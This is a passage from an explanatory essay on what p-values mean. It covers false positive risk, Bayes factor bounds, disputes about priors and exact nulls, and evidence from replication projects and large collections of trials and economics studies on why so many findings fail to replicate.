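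He simulated experiments that each compared two groups of 16, using a t-test with 78% power to detect the difference when there was one. In 100,000 experiments with a real difference, 1,424 gave a p-value between 0.045 and 0.05. In 100,000 with no difference, 511 did, close to the expected 500, since all p-values are equally likely when the null hypothesis is true. If half of all tested effects are real, 511 of the 1,935 results in this range, or 26%, are false positives. If only a tenth are real, 76% are.

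The two ways of counting differ in how much evidence they take a result to provide. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, use one before the experiment and the other after it. Before the experiment, if the prior odds are even, the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one are the power divided by alpha, here about 16 to 1. Once the data are known, the right number is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable those data are if there is a real effect than if there is none. For Colquhoun's results near 0.05, it is 1,424 divided by 511, or 2.8. Ioannidis's gene example mixes the two, because it describes a p-value that barely crosses 0.05 but uses the formula for all significant results. That formula makes the link twelve times as probable, whereas a result that only just reached significance would make it about three times as probable.

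Colquhoun found that the 26% changes little when power is low. Very high power raises it, because a test with 99% power usually gives a p-value far below 0.05 when the effect is real. A p-value of 0.05 from such a test therefore favours the null hypothesis. For a normally distributed estimate, it does so by more than four to one, which turns an even prior into an 81% probability that the null is true.

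### A lower bound

These results depend on the size of the real effect, which researchers rarely know. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) deal with this by choosing, from a broad family of alternatives, the one that makes the evidence against the null as strong as possible.

When the null hypothesis is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 throughout. When there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. The family represents this by the density

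f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower ξ generally means a stronger tendency towards small p-values. Because the density under the null is 1, f(p) is the Bayes factor in favour of a real effect. The most favourable ξ is the one that makes f(p) largest for the p-value observed. The logarithm of f(p) is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, and its slope with respect to ξ is 1/ξ + ln p. This is zero when ξ = −1/ln p, and putting that value back into f(p) gives

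largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e·p·ln p)

where e is about 2.718. (The derivation requires a p-value below 1/e, or 0.37.) With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null is then at least

(−e·p·ln p) / (1 − e·p·ln p)

At p = 0.05, −e·p·ln p is 0.407, so the data favour a real effect by at most 2.46 to 1, and the null hypothesis still has a probability of at least 29%. That minimum falls to 6.7% at p = 0.005 and 1.8% at p = 0.001. This is one reason Colquhoun advises researchers not to claim a discovery unless p is 0.001 or less.

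Colquhoun describes the 29% as a minimum that holds whatever the shape of the prior. That claim is too strong, since his own simulation gave 26%. The simulation assumed a single effect size, a case the family doesn't cover. For a normally distributed estimate and a two-sided test, the most favourable single effect size gives a Bayes factor of 3.4 at p = 0.05, and a false positive risk of 23%. The exact minimum therefore depends on which alternatives one allows, but with an even prior all of these calculations put it far above 5%.

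### Disputes about the prior

Critics have objected most often to the prior, the probability that a finding is true before the study is done. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, complained within months that Ioannidis's paper had begged the question, because nobody can know this probability. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, adds that researchers cannot simply count a field's false positives, since they would need more significance tests to identify them. Estimates of the number from published data therefore need their own assumptions.

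Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call Colquhoun's assumption that 10% of tested hypotheses are true "wholly unrealistic". They asked 11 senior colleagues in physiology how often experiments had supported their hypotheses, and the answers averaged 70%. Of 25 recent papers, mostly on cardiovascular biology, 22 reported support for their hypotheses. In Colquhoun's example of 1,000 tests, the false positive risk would fall to 5% if 55% of the hypotheses were true.

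However, both surveys count significant results, which include false positives, and the second leaves out unpublished results. With 80% power, studies would support their hypotheses only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. Twenty-two out of 25, or 88%, therefore looks more like selective publication than good guessing, though the sample is small. The 5% also applies to all results at or below 0.05 taken together, and a result close to 0.05 would have a higher risk of being a false positive.

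Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of "The reproducibility of research"*, deals with the unknown prior by choosing a false positive risk and calculating the prior it would require. For a result with p = 0.05 to carry a false positive risk of 5%, the researcher must have been 87% sure of a real effect beforehand. Colquhoun doubts that a journal would accept a paper that openly relied on such a prior. Alternatively, researchers can report only the Bayes factor, around 3 at p = 0.05, and let readers supply the prior. This seems a good answer to the complaint that the prior is unknown, because anyone who reads p = 0.05 as a 5% risk has already assumed a prior without stating it.

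The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a more basic objection to these calculations. In *TragiComedy hour* (Mayo, 2016), she imagines an urn full of null hypotheses, half of them true. The probability of drawing a true one is 50%, but Mayo calls it a fallacy to infer that the particular hypothesis drawn, say about how far gravity bends light, has a 50% probability of being true. One can also describe the urn in many ways, each with a different share of true nulls. And a field could achieve a low false positive risk by testing only safe ideas. Stanley Prusiner, by contrast, went through ten years of failed experiments before he transmitted the agent he called a prion, at a time when few believed that infection was possible without genetic material. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, conclude that false positive risks of this kind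 are irrelevant to judging a statistical test.

Colquhoun replies by imagining a researcher who spends a lifetime testing drugs one at a time. Some fraction of the drugs work, and that fraction is an ordinary frequency that one could in principle measure. This frequency is enough for calculating how often the researcher will make false claims, but not for judging a single drug about which the researcher knows more, such as how it acts on cells, because that drug is no longer a random draw. Many Bayesians would accept Mayo's point and use a prior for that particular drug that expresses a judgement rather than a frequency. Either way, Mayo's objection does not support reading p as the probability of the null, since on her view the test does not supply such a probability.

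### Disputes about the exact null

The calculations of Colquhoun and of Sellke and colleagues also put a large share of the prior on an effect of exactly zero, which can greatly affect the result. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, gave the null a prior of 50% and spread the rest over a range of possible effects. A result at p = 0.05 then gives the null a posterior of 52% with 50 observations and 82% with 1,000. In a larger sample, a smaller observed effect gives p = 0.05, and an effect that close to zero fits the null better than most of the alternatives.

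The statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger (a different Berger) replied in the same year that the null's posterior probability is large only because its prior probability is. They doubted that most researchers would put even 10% on the null, since experiments are often meant to disprove it. With a 10% prior on the null, Colquhoun's Bayes factor of 2.8 gives a false positive risk of about 4%, slightly below the p-value. Colquhoun thinks they overestimate researchers' ability to guess results, since most bright ideas turn out to be wrong.

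In a 2019 critique of Colquhoun, Arandjelović disputed the idea that a true effect can be exactly zero. Colquhoun had given the example of two groups that get the same pill, and Arandjelović objected that no two pills are identical. Colquhoun dismisses this as pedantry, but he also gives two better answers. First, a narrow range of effects around zero gives much the same results as an exact zero. Berger and Delampady had also examined this question in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (1987). Second, a Bayes factor of 3 is weak evidence for a real effect whether or not anyone believes in an exact zero.

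Both answers work for a drug that may have practically no effect. They are less convincing where nearly everything has some effect, as Cohen thought was usual in psychology. In those cases, the researcher mainly wants to know the direction of the effect.

### When the misreading gives the right number

A p-value can equal a posterior probability about the direction of an effect. Llewelyn (2025), in *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*, gives the example of a trial in which 100 patients have blood pressure that is on average 2 mmHg lower on a drug than without it. The standard error, which measures how far such an average typically differs from the true value, is 1 mmHg. If the true difference were zero, the probability of an average reduction of 2 mmHg or more would be 0.023, which is the one-sided p-value.

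Suppose that all true differences, positive or negative, were equally likely beforehand. After the trial, the true difference has a normal distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Zero lies two standard deviations below the centre, so the probability that the true difference is zero or negative is also 0.023. The two numbers are equal because the normal curve is symmetrical and both calculations use the same distance between 0 and 2. Casella and Berger used such results in 1987 to reconcile p-values with Bayesian probabilities in one-sided tests. The usual two-sided p-value, here 0.046, is twice the probability that the true difference has the opposite sign to the observed one.

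Colquhoun calls it a parlour trick to choose a prior that makes the two numbers agree, unless there is hard evidence for that prior. In the blood pressure example, the prior would make a true difference of 200 mmHg as likely as one of 2 mmHg, which nobody believes. Llewelyn defends the prior with replication data. Combined with Llewelyn's method of predicting replications, it implies that if a study has a two-sided p of 0.05, a repeat of the same size has a 28% chance of being significant. The frequency estimated from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical trials, is 29%.

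This agreement depends on an unusual definition of a successful replication. With a standard error of 1 mmHg, a repeat study is significant at the two-sided 0.05 level if it finds a difference of at least 1.96 mmHg, but Llewelyn's calculation requires 2.77 mmHg. With the ordinary threshold, the same prior predicts success 50% of the time, far more than the estimated 29%. The replication data are therefore evidence against this prior, and suggest that true effects tend to be smaller than those first observed. If true differences in blood pressure clustered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, the probability that the true difference in Llewelyn's example had the opposite sign to the observed one would be 7.9%, more than three times the one-sided p-value.

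## Replication projects and large collections of published results

Colquhoun and his critics disagreed about what share of tested effects are real, and neither side had measured it. Researchers can estimate it roughly from large sets of studies. They can repeat published studies and count how many replicate, or use thousands of published results to infer the true effects that probably produced them. Both methods replace an assumed prior with one estimated from data, but they rely on other assumptions, some of which strongly affect the estimates.

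### Repeating published studies

The best-known replication project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Each team usually took the last experiment in an article and chose one key result before collecting data. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review the design, and registered their plans publicly. The project reported every outcome, so selective publication could not inflate the success rate.

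Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported significant results (counting four with p-values just above 0.05). Replications of 35 of those 97 (36%) found a significant result in the same direction. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect effects as large as those first reported, so about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately estimated.

Results with smaller original p-values replicated more often. Replications succeeded in 20 of 32 cases when the original p-value was below 0.001, 6 of 23 when it was between 0.02 and 0.04, and 2 of 11 when it was above 0.04. Even in the first group, the success rate was far below the 99.9% expected by someone who reads p = 0.001 as the chance that a repeat would fail. Surprising results also replicated somewhat less often, as expected if surprise reflects a low prior probability.

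A newer project covers more fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The project was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. About half of the tests used existing data that the original researchers had not used, and the rest collected new data. Median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. The result was significant in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%), or for 49.3% of papers if each paper counts equally.

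The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from counting a replication as successful only if the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval, so a real effect that turns out smaller can count as a failure. The highest comes from pooling the original and replication data, so a strong original result can outweigh a failed replication.

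### Why a failed replication does not show that the null is true

The count alone can't show that the other 62 effects in the psychology project do not exist, because the share of false positives it implies depends on how often repeats of real effects succeed. If a null hypothesis is true, a repeat will be significant in the original direction 2.5% of the time. If every real effect was as large as first reported, 92% of repeats of real effects would succeed. On these rough assumptions, 35 successes in 97 would mean that about 62% of the original findings were false positives.

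Every effect could instead have been real but half as large as reported. The average effect did shrink by about half in the replications, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. A test with 92% power to detect the full effect has only about 39% power to detect half of it, which predicts 38 successes with no false positives among the original results. The original results probably included both false positives and real effects that were overestimated.

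Estimates of real effects shrink when studies are replicated because significance depends partly on luck. When power is low, a study usually reaches significance only if it happens to overestimate the effect, and journals that prefer significant results then publish the overestimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Circumstances can also change between the original study and the replication. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today must choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and the wrong choice could hide a real effect. In their project, replications of 24 of the 274 claims gave significant results in the opposite direction to the original. If every null hypothesis had been true, chance would have produced only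 about seven. Some of these reversed results therefore probably reflect a real effect that differed from the one first reported.

The Open Science Collaboration concluded that it had established none of its effects as true and none as false.

### Working backwards from 23,551 clinical trials

In medicine, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated the spread of true effects without repeating any studies. They took the main efficacy result from each of 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database. Dividing an estimated effect by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p of 0.05. Dividing the unknown true effect by the same standard error gives what they call the signal-to-noise ratio. The two are related as follows:

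z = signal-to-noise ratio + noise

The noise in any particular trial is unknown, but it is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Because the variances of independent quantities add, subtracting 1 from the variance of the z-statistics gives the variance of the signal-to-noise ratios. To capture the shape of the distribution too, van Zwet and colleagues fitted the z-statistics with a mixture of four normal curves centred on zero and subtracted 1 from the variance of each. The narrowest curve, which accounts for 32% of trials, has a standard deviation of 1.17 and so a variance of about 1.37. The true ratios for these trials therefore have a variance of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.61.

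They then simulated a million trials from this distribution, each with a known true effect, an observed result and an exact repeat with fresh noise. Selecting the simulated trials with a given p-value shows what that p-value means in a typical trial.

| Two-sided p-value | Estimated direction is right | Exact repeat is significant in the same direction | Median ratio of estimated to true effect |
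|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 91% | 26% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 1.56 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 98% | 48% | 1.41 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 99% | 58% | 1.35 |
| Below 0.001 | 100% | 86% | 1.16 |

A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is thus a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, which half of such trials overestimate by at least 56%. The direction is also less certain than the p-value alone would imply. The estimated risk that it is wrong is 5%, whereas the risk would be between 0.5% and 2.5% if all true effects were equally likely beforehand.

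Most repeats are non-significant because the trials have low power. Their median power is 13%, and only 12% of trials reach the 80% that researchers usually plan for. Non-significant repeats are therefore normal for results in this range, even when the effect is real.

The method is limited by its assumption that small effects are more common than large ones, and the Cochrane Database is not a random sample of trials. It also gives no false positive risk in Colquhoun's sense, because none of the four curves assigns any probability to an effect of exactly zero. In *p values and statistical practice 2* (2015), Gelman defends this choice for fields such as epidemiology and political science, where true effects are typically not zero. In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), Gelman adds that findings are hard to sort into true and false because statistical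 claims are only loosely linked to scientific hypotheses.

### Lower estimates of the false positive risk

Other researchers keep the null hypothesis as an effect of exactly zero and try to estimate how often it is true. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, collected 5,322 p-values from abstracts in four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal. P-values are spread evenly when the null is true and bunch near zero when an effect is real, so Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of the two patterns to the values below 0.05. They estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives.

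Flexible analysis could make this method less accurate. A researcher who tests 20 true null hypotheses and reports only the smallest p-value will also produce p-values that cluster near zero. Leek simulated this case in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (Simply Statistics, 2013) and found that the method was still fairly accurate when the true rate was around 14%.

Another difficulty is that a study with a tiny real effect and very low power produces p-values almost as evenly spread as those from a true null. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, avoid this by estimating only the *maximum* false positive risk. Suppose that 30 of 100 studies give significant results. In the worst case, the studies detect every real effect, so all 70 non-significant results come from true nulls. Those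 70 make up 95% of the true nulls, so there are about 74 in all, and the other four or so are false positives. That is 12% of the 30 significant results. In general, if D is the share of all tests that are significant,

maximum false positive risk = (1/D − 1) × α/(1 − α)

Journals leave out many non-significant results, so Schimmack and Bartoš estimated D from the spread of the significant ones. For clinical trials in five medical journals, they estimated D at about 30% and the maximum false positive risk at 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 21%. In the Cochrane data, 29% of trials are significant, so the formula also gives a maximum of 13%, although the true maximum would be higher if many non-significant trials are missing.

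These results are strong evidence against the claim that most published findings are false, at least for trials in leading medical journals. They are close to the 15% that Ioannidis's own formula gives for well-run trials. But they cover all significant results together, so a result close to p = 0.05 is more likely to be false than these figures suggest.

### Estimates from 16% to 65% in economics

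Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, estimates the risk that a null hypothesis is true when a result only just reaches significance. The study uses 2,082 significant results from 663 articles in leading economics journals. Most of the articles report randomised trials or natural experiments, in which an event or policy sorts people into groups almost as if by chance. Lang assumes that some null hypotheses are exactly true and that the rest involve real effects, with small ones more common than large ones. True nulls make the number of results fall steeply just above the threshold, while real effects produce a long tail of stronger results. Lang estimates the share of each by finding the mixture of these two patterns that best fits the data.

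In the basic model, 45% of the tested null hypotheses are true, which is close to the even prior in one of Colquhoun's examples. The resulting false positive risk is also similar, at 31% for results that only just reach significance. Across all significant results, the risk is about 10%.

Lang prefers a model that also allows researchers to understate their standard errors, for which there is evidence from several common methods in economics. It also allows journals to reject some results just above the threshold. These are the estimated shares of true nulls among results at p = 0.05:

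| Model | All tests | One test per article |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31% | 48% |
| Standard errors may be too small | 68% | 69% |
| Also allows selection just above the threshold | 65% | 68% |

In the preferred model, the test statistics vary 1.64 times as much as they should. A reported statistic of 1.96 is therefore equivalent to about 1.2, and the correct p-value is about 0.23 instead of 0.05. If this model is right, the 65% applies to results whose reported p-values are wrong, which is a separate problem from misreading a correct p-value.

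Lang notes that the preferred model predicts about 10 successful replications in a project that repeated 18 economics experiments, and 11 succeeded. This is weak support for the model, because overestimates of real effects in the original experiments would also have lowered the number of successes.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate a smooth distribution of true effects, as van Zwet and colleagues do, but correct for selective publication and get very different results. At p = 0.05, the probability that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. In experimental economics, the p-value would have to be below 0.00006 for this probability to reach 80%.

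Across 70 replications, the model's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the outcomes. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so neither method is very good at telling which studies will replicate, though the model's forecasts were about right on average.

If true effects follow a smooth distribution, the probability that an effect is exactly zero is zero, so Vu and Faridani instead estimate how often the true effect is "near null", meaning so small that a repeat with the same sample size would have less than a 5% chance of finding a significant result in the effect's direction. In experimental economics, a result at p = 0.05 has a 16% probability of being near null. A successful repeat lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small real effects often fail to replicate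 too.

The difference between 16% and 65% has several sources. The definition of "no effect" seems to matter least, since Lang's estimates hardly changed when he counted very small effects as null. Lang's other modelling choices matter much more. The estimate is 31% in the basic model, 68% if the model allows for standard errors that are too small, and 77% if it instead allows for journals rejecting some results above the threshold (although Lang finds that this last version implies selection over an improbably wide range). The shape of the model probably matters too, because a smooth distribution spreads the effects that Lang would count as exactly zero over a range of small values.

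The choice of studies can make an even larger difference. The 16% comes from 18 laboratory experiments, and the same method applied to 21 social science experiments gives 76%. Both estimates are rough because they come from so few studies.

Vu and Faridani also analysed a large collection of economics results that overlaps with Lang's. For results at p = 0.05, they estimate replication probabilities of 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for natural experiments. The estimates for natural experiments are hard to reconcile with Lang's preferred model. If 65% of the null hypotheses were true, the replication rate could reach only about 43% even if every real effect replicated. But if Lang is right about the standard errors, Vu and Faridani have mistaken some noise for real effects. So the disagreement is partly about whether economists calculate standard errors correctly. On either account,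 the probability of a negligible effect is well above 5%.

### Did the misreading help cause the replication crisis?

The misreading could plausibly contribute to the low replication rates. A researcher who believes that p = 0.04 leaves a 4% chance that the null is true has little reason to repeat the study or recruit a larger sample, and an editor who believes the same has little reason to ask for either. The misreading may also make flexible analysis seem harmless. If p were the probability of the null given the data, the number of other analyses the researcher tried would seem irrelevant.

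The usual explanations for failed replications are small samples, journals that prefer significant results and researchers who report their best analysis. These would produce many failures even if everyone knew the definition of p. Tyner and colleagues list them among the popular explanations and do not mention misread p-values. The Open Science Collaboration likewise points to low power combined with selective publication.

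Vu and Faridani attribute low replication rates mainly to low statistical power. Their model predicts replication rates fairly well without including flexible analysis. They also note that some natural experiments in economics show more signs of flexible analysis than randomised trials do, yet have higher predicted replication rates, apparently because their samples are larger. If journals select studies only by p-value, selection does not change the mix of true effects among studies with the same p-value.

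This argument does not entirely rule out the other causes. Selective publication still affects how many weak results enter the literature. The argument against flexible analysis as a cause is stronger for small adjustments, such as reporting a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049, than for choosing the best of 20 analyses.

No study appears to have separated the effect of the misreading from these other causes. The surveys measured what researchers believe and the replication projects measured whether findings hold up, but nobody seems to have measured both for the same researchers. A first step would be to compare the replication rates of researchers who misread p with those of researchers who don't. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the misreading may lower replication rates by encouraging small samples and flexible analysis.

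The misreading more clearly affects how alarming a failed replication looks. Valentin Amrhein, Fränzi Korner-Nievergelt and Tobias Roth, in an abstract quoted by Gelman (2017), argue that sorting results by significance can make studies seem irreproducible. With 40% power, two studies of the same real effect will both be significant only about one time in six. A reader who thinks a significant result is 95% certain to be true, or to replicate, will see a contradiction when the second study is not significant, though both studies may just have been too small to detect the effect reliably. Tyner and colleagues consider overconfidence a bigger problem than failed replications, and reading p as the probability that the null hypothesis is true is one way to become overconfident.
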